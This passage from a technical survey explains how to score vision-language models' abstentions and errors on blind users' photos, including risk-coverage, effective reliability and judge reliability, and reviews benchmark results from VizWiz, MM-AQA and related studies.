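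Another recent approach damages the photo further and checks how the answer changes. *HalluPrism* (Prakash, Dasgupta and Chakraborty, 2026) reran VLMs on blurred, cropped, darkened and noisy versions of each photo, then on a blank image, and once more with a prompt to recheck the answer. On VizWiz, the pattern of changes predicted failures with an AUC of 0.817, against 0.707 for the model's confidence alone. However, *HalluPrism* put all wrong VizWiz answers into one category, "answerability failure", so the result doesn't show that the method can tell blur from bad framing. The method also takes seven runs of the model per question.

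A better test of diagnosis would change one thing at a time. *VB* does this for questions about what is visible in a scene. It makes small edits to a photo or question and checks that a model changes its verdict only when the evidence has changed. The model must also give the reason. For blind users' photos, someone building such a test could collect pairs of shots of the same medicine box, with the expiry date visible in only one, and ask the same question about both.

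## Measuring how well a model abstains

After labelling the test questions, a builder has to choose how to score a model's replies, and that choice can change which model ranks highest. Some scores measure only whether the model declined the right questions, and others only whether its answers were correct. An app for blind users needs both, since a model can decline every unanswerable question and still misread a pill bottle that a sighted person could read.

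### Counting correct and needless abstentions

The simplest scores compare the decision to answer or decline with the answerability label. Huh and colleagues scored both their models and their expert describers this way. According to the crowd's labels for the 600 questions, the experts declined 131 unanswerable questions and attempted 309 answerable ones, but they also declined 61 answerable questions and attempted 99 unanswerable ones.

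Abstention precision is the share of abstentions that were correct. Abstention recall is the share of unanswerable questions that the expert or model declined:

$$P = \frac{131}{131 + 61} \approx 0.68 \qquad R = \frac{131}{131 + 99} \approx 0.57$$

F1 combines the two in a kind of average that stays close to the lower one:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R} \approx 0.62$$

That score is less respectable than it looks, because a program that declined everything would have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.38 (230 of 600) and an F1 of 0.55, only 0.07 below the experts. F1 also depends on which class is treated as positive. The same expert replies score 0.79 when the positive class is "answerable".

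Precision also depends on the share of questions that are unanswerable. In this sample the share is 38%, compared with 28.63% in the 2018 release of VizWiz. If the experts made errors at the same rates on the VizWiz mix, their recall would stay at 0.57, but their precision would fall to 0.58. On a test set that is half unanswerable, like the one He and Chen built, their precision would rise to 0.78. So precision and F1 figures from different test sets are not comparable, even when the people or models being tested make errors at the same rates.

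A model can also score well without using the photo. He and Chen trained a small classifier on the text of MM-UPD, a set of solvable and unsolvable multiple-choice questions, using the questions and answer options but not the images. It correctly predicted whether a question was labeled answerable 90% of the time. On their own questions, which they had filtered to remove clues in the text, the same kind of classifier got 48%, about chance. Anyone who reports a high F1 should rerun the test without the images.

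Precision and recall need a yes-or-no decision, but many models produce a score for how likely a question is to be unanswerable. Average precision, which Gurari and colleagues used for their answerability models, works on the scores directly. It is the area under the curve of precision against recall. To compute it, rank the questions from most to least likely to be unanswerable and go down the list. At each unanswerable question, note the precision so far, and then average those values. With $U$ unanswerable questions and $P_k$ for the precision among the top $k$:

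$$AP = \frac{1}{U} \sum_{k \,:\, \text{question } k \text{ is unanswerable}} P_k$$

For a ranked list of five questions with the unanswerable ones in first and third place, average precision is $(1 + 2/3)/2 \approx 0.83$. Average precision is useful for comparing models before anyone has picked a cut-off. But an app has to run at one cut-off, and two models with the same average precision can behave quite differently there.

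None of these scores measures whether the answers are correct. If a model calls the can of beans "strawberries in syrup", that still counts as a success because the question was answerable and the model attempted it.

### What VQA accuracy rewards

The usual score for the answers themselves is VQA accuracy, which comes from the dataset of the same name. An answer gets full marks if at least three people gave it, and otherwise a third of a mark for each person who did. With $m$ for the number of people whose answer matches:

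$$\text{Acc} = \min\left(\frac{m}{3},\, 1\right)$$

There is a complication. A person's answer can only be compared with the other nine, so the official code puts the model on the same footing. As VQA's *Results Format Overview* explains, it averages the score over every set of nine people out of the ten. If $k$ of the ten gave the model's answer, then $k$ of those sets leave out one match and the other $10-k$ leave out none:

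$$\text{Acc} = \frac{1}{10}\left[k \min\left(\frac{k-1}{3}, 1\right) + (10-k)\min\left(\frac{k}{3}, 1\right)\right]$$

This works out at 0.3 for one match, 0.6 for two, 0.9 for three and 1 for four or more.

VizWiz scores "unanswerable" like any other answer that people may have given. If seven workers declined a question and the other three wrote "soup", the label is "unanswerable" and a model that declines gets 1. A model that replies "soup" gets 0.9, so it loses only 0.1 for answering a question that most people could not answer.

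The bus pass in the earlier table has the opposite problem. If answers are compared exactly as written, the most common spelling of the date has two votes and scores 0.6, while "unanswerable" has three and scores 0.9. Before comparing answers, the official code lowercases them, turns number words into digits and replaces most punctuation with spaces. That should merge "July 8, 2011" with "july 8 2011", but "7/8/11" remains a different answer.

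Exact matching also penalizes models that answer in sentences. Unless one of the workers wrote the same words, "I can't tell from this photo" scores 0, the same as a made-up answer.

A model can therefore earn most of its overall score by answering "unanswerable". Gurari and colleagues trained three models on VizWiz alone. The models scored about 0.80 on questions in the "unanswerable" category, about 0.27 on those in the "other" category, which covers most questions about products and text, and about 0.47 overall. Since "unanswerable" questions made up 34.6% of the data, they contributed roughly 60% of the overall score. Three models that had never trained on VizWiz scored between 0.13 and 0.15 overall. A program that replied "unanswerable" to every question would have scored much higher, with at least 0.28 if its reply matched both of the set responses for declining.

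### Coverage and risk

The alternative is to treat abstaining as a separate decision from answering. Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable Visual Question Answering*, split the system into a model that produces an answer and a selection function $g$ that determines whether the user sees it. For question $x_i$, $g(x_i)$ is 1 if the system gives the answer and 0 if it withholds it. The selection function usually compares a confidence score with a threshold.

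Coverage is the share of the $n$ questions that the system answers, and risk is the error rate on those questions:

$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g(x_i) \qquad R = \frac{\sum_i \left(1 - \text{Acc}_i\right) g(x_i)}{\sum_i g(x_i)}$$

Here $R$ is risk, not the recall above. Lowering the threshold raises coverage and usually raises risk. Plotting risk against coverage at every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve.

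Suppose a model answers ten questions, and when its answers are ranked from most to least confident, the fourth, seventh, eighth and tenth are wrong. If the system gives only the top three answers, coverage is 30% and risk is zero. With four answers, risk rises to 25%, with six it falls to 16.7%, and with all ten it is 40%. Coverage at a fixed risk is the largest coverage that keeps risk within a set limit. Here it is 60% for a limit of 20% and 30% for a limit of 1%.

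Ranking models by how many questions they can answer at a fixed risk can reverse a ranking based on accuracy. Whitehead and colleagues tested two models, CLIP-ViL and ViLBERT, on ordinary photos from VQA 2.0. CLIP-ViL was more accurate (70.0% against 67.5%). But when each model's own probabilities were used as confidence, CLIP-ViL could answer only 6.8% of the questions at 1% risk, while ViLBERT could answer 7.5%. CLIP-ViL's probabilities were slightly worse at identifying which questions it would answer correctly.

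The area under the risk-coverage curve summarizes a model's risk across all thresholds in one number. Papers often abbreviate it to AUC, which is also the abbreviation for the ranking score used for answerability probes, but here lower is better. It is less useful for an app than coverage at a chosen risk, because it includes the right-hand end of the curve, where the model answers nearly every question.

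Measuring coverage at 1% risk requires a large test set. If a model answers 90 questions, a single mistake puts its risk at 1.1%, so on a set of 600 questions the result may depend on one or two answers. The figure is also a best case, because it uses the threshold that works best on the test questions themselves. A real app has to set its threshold beforehand on other data. Whitehead and colleagues found that using separate data to set the threshold made little difference when both sets came from VQA 2.0. But Dancette, Whitehead and colleagues (2023) warn in *Improving Selective Visual Question Answering by Learning from Your Peers* that a threshold chosen for a certain risk does not carry over to data of a different kind. A threshold tuned on sharp photos from the web could let through many more errors on blind people's photos.

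A model can also achieve low risk by answering only the easy questions. A system that names colours but declines to read any text might have low risk at 40% coverage, yet be no help with reading a medicine label. Reporting coverage separately for each type of question would reveal this.

### Putting a price on wrong answers

A person may find it hard to say what risk they would accept, and easier to say how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer. Whitehead and colleagues built a score around that comparison, called effective reliability. A right answer earns its VQA accuracy, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong answer costs $c$:

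$$\Phi_c(x) = \begin{cases} \text{Acc}(x) & \text{if the system answers and } \text{Acc}(x) > 0 \\ -c & \text{if the system answers and } \text{Acc}(x) = 0 \\ 0 & \text{if the system abstains} \end{cases}$$

The final score is the average over all questions.

The cost also determines when the system should answer. Suppose an answer has probability $p$ of being right, and treat answers as simply right or wrong. Answering earns 1 with probability $p$ and loses $c$ with probability $1-p$, so it beats abstaining when

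$$p - (1-p)\,c > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

At $c=1$ the system should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. At $c=10$ the threshold is 91%, and at $c=100$ it is 99%. We can also calculate $c$ from a threshold, and it may be better to ask users for the threshold. For someone who wants to hear the brand of a soup whenever the answer is at least 80% likely to be right, $c=4$. An app could use a low $c$ for questions about pillows and a very high one for questions about medication.

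The rule works only if $p$ matches the model's actual accuracy. If answers given with 95% confidence are right only 70% of the time, the system will answer too often. Whitehead and colleagues instead try different thresholds on a validation set and keep the one with the highest effective reliability.

The reported results for CLIP-ViL show how quickly the penalty $c$ for each wrong answer can outweigh the points for right ones. Per 100 questions, the model earned 70.0 points of VQA accuracy and gave about 22.3 answers that matched nobody's. If it always answers, it scores $70.0 - 22.3 = 47.7$ at $c=1$, but about $-153$ at $c=10$. With the option to abstain, it scored 54.8 at $c=1$ while answering 82% of the questions, and 2.8 at $c=100$ while answering 7%. If it abstained on exactly the questions it would get wrong, it would score 70.0 at any penalty.

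The zero in the formula is there to produce that neat upper limit. An earlier scheme that Whitehead and colleagues drew on also charged something for abstaining, and for blind users there is a case for doing so, because a retake takes effort. If an abstention costs $d$, the threshold drops to

$$p > \frac{c-d}{1+c}$$

With $c=1$ and $d=0.2$, the system should answer when its confidence is at least 40%, instead of 50%. At $c=100$, the same $d$ barely changes the threshold, so the formula without $d$ is close enough for medicine.

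Partial credit is a more serious weakness. The penalty applies only if an answer matches none of the ten people. For the last pills question in the earlier table, one of the ten workers guessed "vitamins", so a model that gives the same answer earns 0.3 even when $c=100$. This will happen often on VizWiz, where the instructions told workers to guess. A stricter version would apply the penalty $c$ whenever fewer than, say, three people gave the answer, though it would also penalize some good readings of difficult photos.

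Differences in wording can cause the opposite error, where a correct answer is marked wrong. One worker read the label in another pills photo as "citalopram 20mg tablets". If the worker is right, a model that replies "citalopram 20 mg" has read the label correctly but still loses the full $c$. Whitehead and colleagues checked by hand the answers marked wrong at $c=100$ and found that the vast majority really were wrong. Removing the unfair penalties did not change how the methods ranked. But those models chose from a fixed list of common short answers. A modern VLM that writes whole sentences would need a more flexible way to match answers before a 100-point penalty for a mismatch would be fair.

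### Two systems on the same 100 questions

In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, 30 are unanswerable. System A answers all of them and gets 55 right. System B abstains on 27 of the unanswerable questions and 13 of the answerable ones, and gets 50 of its 60 answers right. The last column shows results for a program that never answers. To keep the arithmetic simple, every answer scores either 1 or 0.

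| | System A | System B | Constant silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 55 | 50 | 0 |
| Wrong answers | 45 | 10 | 0 |
| Abstention precision | undefined | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Abstention recall | 0 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Abstention F1 | 0 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| VQA accuracy, counting "unanswerable" as an answer | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| Coverage | 100% | 60% | 0% |
| Risk | 45% | 16.7% | undefined |
| Effective reliability, $c=1$ | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 |
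| Effective reliability, $c=10$ | −3.95 | −0.50 | 0 |

System A gives five more right answers than System B, but also 35 more wrong ones. Counting only right answers would favor System A. System B is better if a wrong answer does more than a seventh as much harm as a right answer does good, which must be true for almost any question a blind person would bother to ask.

At $c=10$, System B scores worse than a system that never answers. Its answers are right 83% of the time, and breaking even at that penalty requires at least 91%. It falls behind once $c$ passes 5. This is a reason to raise its threshold, so that it answers only the questions it is surest of, rather than switch it off. A risk-coverage curve would show whether some group of System B's answers is nearly always right, but the table can't, because it has only one threshold per system.

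Some of System B's 13 abstentions on answerable questions may have been useful. Suppose System B is System A with a selection function added, so that both would give the same answers. System A gets 15 of the 70 answerable questions wrong and System B gets only 7 wrong, so the other 8 must be among the 13 that System B declined. Abstention precision counts all 13 as errors, even though 8 of them spared the user a wrong answer. Counting those 8 as useful brings the total to 35 of System B's 40 abstentions, or 88% instead of 68%. Effective reliability handles this correctly because it scores a withheld mistake as zero instead of $-c$.

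Effective reliability is easy to miscalculate on VizWiz, however, because a model trained on VizWiz may output the word "unanswerable" as its answer. The scoring code needs to convert that word into an abstention before computing the score. If the code treats it as an ordinary answer, System B gains 27 points for its correct abstentions and loses 13 for the needless ones, which raises its score at $c=1$ from 0.40 to 0.54.

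It would help if papers published the underlying counts. *Knowing When Not to Answer* sorts every reply into one of five groups. System B gave 50 right answers, 7 wrong answers and 13 abstentions on answerable questions, and 27 abstentions and 3 answers on unanswerable ones. Most of the table can be calculated from these five counts. So can two accuracies that are easier to interpret than F1, the share of answerable questions answered correctly and the share of unanswerable questions declined. These are 71% and 90% for System B, and 79% and 0% for System A.

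A single score can hide a large difference between a model's accuracy on answerable questions and its accuracy on unanswerable ones. On one part of its test, *Knowing When Not to Answer* compared two systems in which a second step checks the first answer and can replace it with "I don't know". Their best overall scores, on a version of the Matthews correlation coefficient where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, were almost equal, at 0.287 for the system built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.278 for the one built on GPT-5. But across prompts, the Claude system declined 83 to 92% of the unanswerable questions and correctly answered only 36 to 39% of the answerable ones, while the GPT-5 system declined 59 to 66% and correctly answered 54 to 59%. The Claude system might be preferable for reading pill bottles, but the GPT-5 system is surely preferable for sorting laundry.

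### Recognizing an abstention in free text

All of these scores require knowing which replies are abstentions. That was simple when models chose from a list of short answers, but a VLM's reply can be harder to classify. It might write, "The color suggests it might be a jar of pasta sauce", and then add that the text is not legible enough to identify the product.

*Dr. No* (2026) avoids the problem by using a multiple-choice version of UNK-VQA in which "Unanswerable" is one of the options. This makes scoring trivial, but it also signals to the model that it can decline. That matters because He and Chen's models identified most unanswerable questions when asked to look for them, but few when simply asked the question, as an app's users would ask it.

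*Knowing When Not to Answer* searches each reply for a long list of phrases that signal abstention. This method takes little compute, and anyone can reproduce it. It will miss refusals phrased in ways the list doesn't cover, and it can count an answer as a refusal, as with "I can't tell the brand, but these are kidney beans" when the user only asked what was in the can.

Researchers now commonly use another model to classify the replies. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), a study of questions that a robot must answer about its surroundings, gives GPT-4o the question and the reply and asks whether the reply is an abstention. He and Chen do much the same with an open model, Qwen3.6-27B. Huh and colleagues had GPT-4 label the role of each sentence, and compared its labels with people's on 180 replies. GPT-4's F1 across all the sentence roles was 0.74, compared with 0.79 between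 people.

Even with classifiers that good, we still have to decide how to count mixed replies like the one about pasta sauce. The choice makes a big difference for the experts, because 62% of their replies to questions labelled unanswerable contained an answer. If all of those count as answers, the experts' abstention recall falls from 0.57 to 0.38 or less. I would put hedged guesses in a group of their own, because they don't fit either of the usual groups. A blind user might find "possibly pasta sauce, but I can't read the label" more useful than either a refusal or a confident answer.

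Small errors in detecting abstentions matter most when abstentions are rare. Suppose a model abstains in 5% of its replies, and the classifier mislabels 5% of abstentions and 5% of answers. The measured rate will be $0.05 \times 0.95 + 0.95 \times 0.05 = 9.5\%$, nearly double the true rate. Before trusting a low abstention rate, a builder should read a sample of the replies labeled as abstentions and a sample of those labeled as answers.

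A model can be right to abstain but give the wrong reason. If an app tells the user to move closer when the label is on the other side of the box, the user wastes a retake. *Abstain-R1* (2026), which covers text-only questions, reports both how often the model declines unanswerable questions and how often it declines and correctly explains what is wrong. He and Chen also check explanations. One method in their comparison used a linear probe to decide when to abstain. When the probe indicated abstaining, the reply began with a fixed apology ending in "because", and a small VLM completed the sentence. The method chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81% of the time, but only 26% of its replies had correct content, meaning a right answer or a valid explanation. The same VLM with no abstention method scored 30%.

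### Models as judges

Checking an explanation is harder than spotting a refusal, because the judge has to look at the photo. If VLMs could do this reliably, developers could test thousands of replies without paying people to read them. *VIABLE* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven VLMs as judges of assistance for blind and low-vision people, and the results are discouraging.

The test of the judge started with reference answers to questions about video clips of outdoor walks, indoor scenes and hands handling objects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote each answer to introduce one of twelve kinds of failure, such as misread text, unsafe advice or a contradiction. The judge saw the images, the question and the altered answer. It could name up to two kinds of failure, and scored a point if either was the one introduced. Picking two of the twelve at random would succeed about 17% of the time.

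GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 52.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 45.9%, even though it had written the failures. The best open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, scored 24.6%. When an answer contained two planted failures, GPT-5.4 found both only 20.6% of the time.

Of the twelve failures, the most relevant here is giving a definite answer about a blurry or ambiguous scene instead of suggesting another shot or asking for clarification. Zhao and colleagues list it among the three that even GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 consistently had trouble with as judges. Another of the three is leaving out important visible information or failing to mention visual uncertainty. The first failure may be hard to detect partly because the judge must itself recognize that the image does not support an answer, which is the ability the test is supposed to measure.

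The judges had other faults. When GPT-5.4 compared its own answer with the reference answer, it preferred its own in 94.2% of pairs, whichever came first. Some of those answers may have been better than the reference, so bias may not account for the whole figure, but a builder whose app runs on GPT-5.4 should not use it to grade the app. Three of the open models usually preferred an answer padded with redundant text. When the same judgment was repeated three times, GPT-5.4 gave the same verdict every time for only 65.9% of samples, compared with 90.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

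*VIABLE* used video and artificially planted failures, so its percentages may not hold for VizWiz photos. Two researchers who checked 200 samples found the intended failure in only 94.8% of them. Naming one failure out of twelve is also much harder than deciding whether a reply declines to answer, so the results are not evidence against using a model for the easier task.

Zhao and colleagues tried to improve the judges, but training Qwen3-VL-8B on 10,000 examples barely helped. Giving GPT-5.4 tools such as object detection, and making it check for one group of failures at a time, raised its accuracy by 2 to 6 points, depending on the type of video. A builder can let a model sort replies into answers and abstentions, but because these gains are small, people should look at the photos to decide whether an abstention was justified and whether the reason given was true.

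## Testing models on blind people's photos

Garg and colleagues tested how often VLMs misread household products in 1,859 photos taken by blind people. In one, Gemini 2.5 Flash mistook a can of kidney beans for strawberries. The researchers could identify the product in every photo, so their results measure model errors but don't cover unanswerable questions. The best evidence on unanswerable questions about blind people's photos is a 2024 test of models that are now outdated.

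### Readable photos that models misread

Garg and colleagues started with 23,431 VizWiz photos. They kept those that contained text and that most crowd workers had managed to describe, then hand-picked the pictures that showed a single packaged product. They labeled each product with its name, brand and variety, such as "kidney beans", "Great Value" and "light red". A second researcher checked every label, and the team dropped any photo it could not agree on. Of the remaining photos, 729 were clean and 1,130 had a flaw that at least four of the five crowd workers had reported.

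All four models received the same prompt asking them to identify the product. Four researchers then scored the 7,436 captions without knowing which model had written each one. A caption counted as correct if it identified the product, brand and variety, allowing for small spelling mistakes and synonyms.

| Photos | Number | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
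| Clean | 729 | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| All flawed photos | 1,130 | 74.9% | 71.7% | 44.1% | 36.1% |
| Blur only | 143 | 78.3% | 79.0% | 49.7% | 51.7% |
| Bad framing only | 250 | 83.6% | 76.4% | 55.6% | 49.6% |
| Rotation only | 55 | 89.1% | 87.3% | 70.9% | 34.5% |
| Blur and rotation | 75 | 57.3% | 66.7% | 36.0% | 18.7% |
| Blur, bad framing and rotation | 132 | 63.6% | 65.2% | 27.3% | 15.9% |

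GPT-4.1 was almost perfect on clean photos, but it failed on a quarter of the flawed ones and on more than a third of those with all three flaws. It did worse still on photos with only blur and rotation, but there were just 75 of them, so the difference may be due to chance. The clean photos also came from blind people, and the models had learned about most of the products, so the flaws probably caused most of the extra errors.

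Garg and colleagues also estimated the effect of each flaw separately, and found that blur cut the odds of a correct caption by 88.3%. Odds are the ratio of correct to incorrect captions, so the drop in accuracy is smaller. For GPT-4.1 and a photo with no other flaw, their estimates correspond to a drop from about 97% to about 82%. Extra flaws also did less damage than their separate effects would suggest, perhaps because a badly blurred label is already hard to read.

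Rotation alone hurt Molmo far more than blur or bad framing alone, but it hurt the other models the least of the three. An app that can detect which way is up can turn a photo upright without bothering the user, so this might be the easiest way to improve Molmo's results.

### What a wrong caption means

GPT-4.1's 25% error rate includes omissions, so it doesn't measure how often the model made things up. For the first of the two Mucinex photos, GPT-4.1 and Gemini both named the brand and the type of medicine, but their captions counted as incorrect because they left out "maximum strength". The strength of a medicine matters, but a user who notices it's missing can at least ask about it.

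Some "correct" captions also contain errors. For the second Mucinex photo, GPT-4.1 reported 14 tablets and Gemini reported 10. Both captions counted as correct, although at least one number must be wrong. The researchers scored captions mainly on the product, brand and variety, and marked them down for other details only if the mistake was serious.

The comparison with sighted people is also limited. When the researchers were unsure about a product, they could look at the crowd workers' captions and search for pictures of it online. A friend glancing at the photo without that help might not recognize every product in the set.

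The prompt included no option to decline. The instructions were to give the type of object, the product, the brand, the variety and visual features, and not to mention blur or say that an object was only partly visible. This keeps captions tidy but leaves out information a blind user needs when the photo is bad.

Some models withheld part of the answer anyway. One blurred photo shows a Yoplait yogurt with a pink top. GPT-4.1 described it as an aluminum can with an unidentifiable brand, while Gemini answered Godiva chocolate, Llama answered Dr Pepper and Molmo answered Eight O'Clock coffee. For a can of Manwich sauce, GPT-4.1 and Llama described the brand as not visible, while Gemini named Campbell's and Molmo named Hunt's. All eight captions were counted as incorrect.

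Garg and colleagues do not report how often the models withheld details in this way, so readers cannot calculate risk or coverage from their results. A score that penalized wrong brands but not missing ones would probably widen GPT-4.1's lead over Gemini in cases like these two. Someone would have to recount the captions to know whether the same is true of the whole set.

The test also covers a narrow part of what blind people photograph. The researchers left out money, printed pages, books, clothing and pictures of several products, mostly because they could not verify the right answer. They also could not reliably label expiry dates or ingredient lists. In the two-week diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, where people could ask about anything, the GPT-4o app correctly answered 57.9% of questions about what an object was. It did better when users wanted to verify something (68.3%)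 or asked about a visual feature such as the colour of a shirt (77.1%). These figures are closer to what a user would experience, but they don't show that GPT-4o is worse than GPT-4.1, because they count abstentions and technical failures against the app and the questions differ from the test's.

### What an instruction to abstain changes

Huh and colleagues tested six VLMs on their 600 VizWiz questions. They first gave each model just the photo and the question. In a second run, they also told the model that it was helping blind and low-vision people and should abstain if a question was unanswerable. The prompt defined a question as unanswerable if the photo was too blurry, bright, dark, obstructed or badly framed to recognize, or did not show the object or text in question.

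The table gives each result without and then with the instruction. The counts are approximate, because they come from rounded rates in the paper.

| Model | Unanswerable questions declined (of 230) | Answerable questions declined (of 370) | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 189 → 202 | 95 → 135 | 0.68 → 0.68 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 97 → 193 | 41 → 108 | 0.52 → 0.64 |
| BLIP-2 | 37 → 168 | 31 → 116 | 0.27 → 0.54 |
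| Gemini | 32 → 117 | 9 → 63 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| LLaVA | 32 → 170 | 8 → 74 | 0.43 → 0.61 |
| InstructBLIP | 23 → 166 | 13 → 146 | 0.25 → 0.41 |

Without the instruction, GPT-4V had an abstention recall of 0.82, and the other five models ranged from 0.10 to 0.42. The instruction raised Gemini's recall from 0.14 to 0.51 and LLaVA's from 0.14 to 0.74. Precision fell for every model except BLIP-2, including from 0.80 to 0.70 for LLaVA and from 0.78 to 0.65 for Gemini.

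The instruction helped LLaVA more than it hurt. LLaVA made about 138 more correct abstentions and 66 more needless ones, and some of the answers it needlessly withheld would have been wrong anyway. The accuracy column allows a rough estimate of how many. Accuracy compares each reply with the crowd's most popular answer, so a correct abstention should usually count as a right answer. LLaVA's accuracy rose by 0.18, or 108 questions, which is 30 fewer than its extra correct abstentions. So LLaVA probably lost around 30 right answers, and the other 36 or so needless abstentions replaced wrong ones.

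The trade-off was much worse for InstructBLIP, which made 143 more correct abstentions but also 133 more needless ones. This suggests that the instruction mostly made it abstain more often, largely regardless of the photo.

GPT-4V gained nothing overall from the instruction because it was already cautious. Without it, the model answered only 41 of the unanswerable questions and 275 of the answerable ones, so the instruction could add at most 41 correct abstentions but up to 275 needless ones. It led to about 13 more correct abstentions and 40 more needless ones. F1 fell from 0.73 to 0.71, and answer accuracy did not change. Even without the instruction, GPT-4V declined 95 answerable questions, compared with 61 for the human experts.

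(GPT-4V's results are less certain than the others. Another table in the paper has refusals in 59% of its replies to unanswerable questions and 38% of its replies to answerable ones, which does not fit a recall of 0.82. The figures used here agree with each other and with a second table in the appendix. If the 59% and 38% are right, GPT-4V was much worse at telling the two kinds of question apart.)

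Huh and colleagues also had the models review and correct their own answers, although this doesn't give a model a better view of a label it has misread. Reviewing raised LLaVA's recall much less than the instruction did, to only 0.23, and lowered GPT-4V's recall to 0.70.

An example in the paper's appendix shows how inconsistent an instructed model can be. A user asked whether the left or right side of a control would turn off an oven. Gemini, with the instruction to abstain, was given the same question and photo five times. It replied once that the image was too blurry, twice that it was the left side, and twice that it was the right. Asking each question only once would miss this inconsistency.

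The developer of an app for blind people writes the prompt that goes to the model with every photo, and can include an instruction to abstain. Adding a good instruction takes almost no effort. Results with the instruction are therefore more relevant to that developer than results without it, though they are a poor guide to how a general chatbot behaves.

### How other software can cancel the instruction

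An instruction may stop working when a builder adds other methods for reducing errors. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Contrast*, studied this problem with visual contrastive decoding, which runs the model on the photo and a noisy copy, then lowers the score of any word the noisy copy also makes likely. The idea is that a word the model would produce from a ruined photo is probably a guess based on the question.

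Contrastive decoding lowers the score of replies that a ruined photo makes more likely, and these include "I don't know." When nine open models used it without an instruction to abstain, they abstained in only 3 of 21,816 replies to questions about photos of food.

Adding the instruction helps less than one would expect. Let $c$ and $r$ be the log-probabilities of a possible next word for the original and the noisy photo without the instruction, and $g$ and $h$ the same two values with it. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the contrast. Standard contrastive decoding with the instruction gives each word the score

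$$(1+\alpha)\,g - \alpha h$$

Suppose the instruction raises the score of abstaining, compared with some wrong answer, by 2 for the original photo and by 3 for the noisy one. With $\alpha = 1$, the instruction then adds only $2 \times 2 - 3 = 1$ in favour of abstaining, half of what it would add without contrastive decoding. Leaving the instruction out for the noisy photo makes the boost too large, at $2 \times 2 = 4$. In one example from the paper, a model with this setting declined about three quarters of all questions about food.

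Zhang and colleagues use a different score:

$$g + \alpha\,(c - r)$$

Here the contrast between the two photos comes only from runs without the instruction, so the instruction adds exactly 2 whatever the value of $\alpha$. Contrastive decoding also discards unlikely words before it compares scores, and without the instruction it discarded the abstention every time in the reported measurements. The method therefore uses the instructed prediction to decide which words to discard, too.

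The researchers tested two versions of the method on 512 VizWiz questions, 166 of them unanswerable. Their measure adds the points for right answers to the share of questions correctly declined. Both versions beat the other methods on all nine models, outscoring the best competitor by an average of 7.4 and 8.4 percentage points. But most of those competitors ran without the abstention instruction, so some of the gain may come from the instruction alone. Both versions also improved effective reliability over ordinary contrastive decoding, at penalties of 1, 10 and 100 per wrong answer. This is reassuring because effective reliability gives no points for abstaining.

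The method needs the model's probabilities for every possible next word, so it suits open models that a builder runs directly. Builders can more easily apply the general lesson, which is to check that a model still abstains after they add anything that changes how it chooses its words.

### Exam questions with the evidence removed

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (April 2026) tests newer models on its benchmark, MM-AQA. The 2,079 questions are adapted from a set of university-level exam questions with images and a set of questions about long documents. About half are unanswerable because software altered the image, the document or the question.

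The benchmark compares an ordinary prompt, which leaves the model free to abstain, with a stronger one that spells out consequences for wrong answers. These are the results for single models that gave an answer with a brief explanation:

| Model | Prompt | Exam: right answers to answerable questions | Exam: unanswerable questions declined | Documents: right answers to answerable questions | Documents: unanswerable questions declined |
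|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | ordinary | 60.7% | 1.2% | 67.3% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | stronger | 59.7% | 41.7% | 64.6% | 71.2% |
| GPT-5 | ordinary | 68.3% | 4.9% | 62.9% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5 | stronger | 61.8% | 37.2% | 61.2% | 53.5% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL 32B | ordinary | 50.0% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 3.6% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL 32B | stronger | 47.3% | 18.2% | 59.8% | 37.9% |

As with the older models on VizWiz, a prompt alone made a large difference. It lowered accuracy on the answerable questions by at most 6.5 points, and Qwen improved slightly on the documents. But no system scored above 65% on both answerable and unanswerable questions.

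That ceiling is weaker evidence about abstention than it seems. No system got more than 68.3% of the answerable questions right under any prompt, so even perfect abstention would have cleared the 65% mark only narrowly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed that mark by 0.4 points on the documents. The answerable questions are hard, and some of the failures will be mistakes in chemistry or engineering rather than in abstention.

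The results for each type of alteration are more useful to someone building an app for blind people. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the stronger prompt and step-by-step reasoning, declined 78.5% of the exam questions that software had rewritten to ask for something unavailable. It declined 43.3% when blur, darkness or an obstruction hid the evidence, and 26.2% when masking or cropping removed it. According to the paper, models abstain when a question is plainly broken but try to fill the gap when part of the evidence remains. Cropping is the closest the benchmark comes to misframing, so models may also guess when a photo cuts off half a label. However, the masking and cropping group had only 80 questions, all from exams.

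The software damaged clean diagrams and pictures to remove the answer, whereas a blind person's photo has accidental flaws, often several at once. Many flawed photos still contain the answer, as the kidney beans photo did. A model tested on altered images might do well by declining to answer whenever it detects damage, which would make it useless to many blind users. He and Chen found an extreme case of this shortcut in TUBench, an earlier benchmark that makes questions about tables unanswerable by blanking out cells. A simple classifier given the images without the questions identified the unanswerable cases with over 99% accuracy.

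MM-AQA's question filtering could also affect the results. Two VLMs tried each altered question, and the pipeline rejected it if both gave an answer with a justification. This removes questions that are still answerable after the alteration, but it may also remove some that models get wrong most confidently, which would make the benchmark easier than it should be. Three people checked a sample of 200 questions from each half, so the labels do not depend only on the models.

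GPT-4V declined 82% of the unanswerable VizWiz questions, while GPT-5, a later model from the same company, declined only 5% of the unanswerable exam questions. This could be because a model is more likely to answer an exam question than one about a blurry picture of a jar, and because the two papers detect abstentions differently. An abstention rate depends on the photos, questions, prompt and scoring as well as the model, so a builder can't assume it will carry over to an app.

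### Videos and newer models

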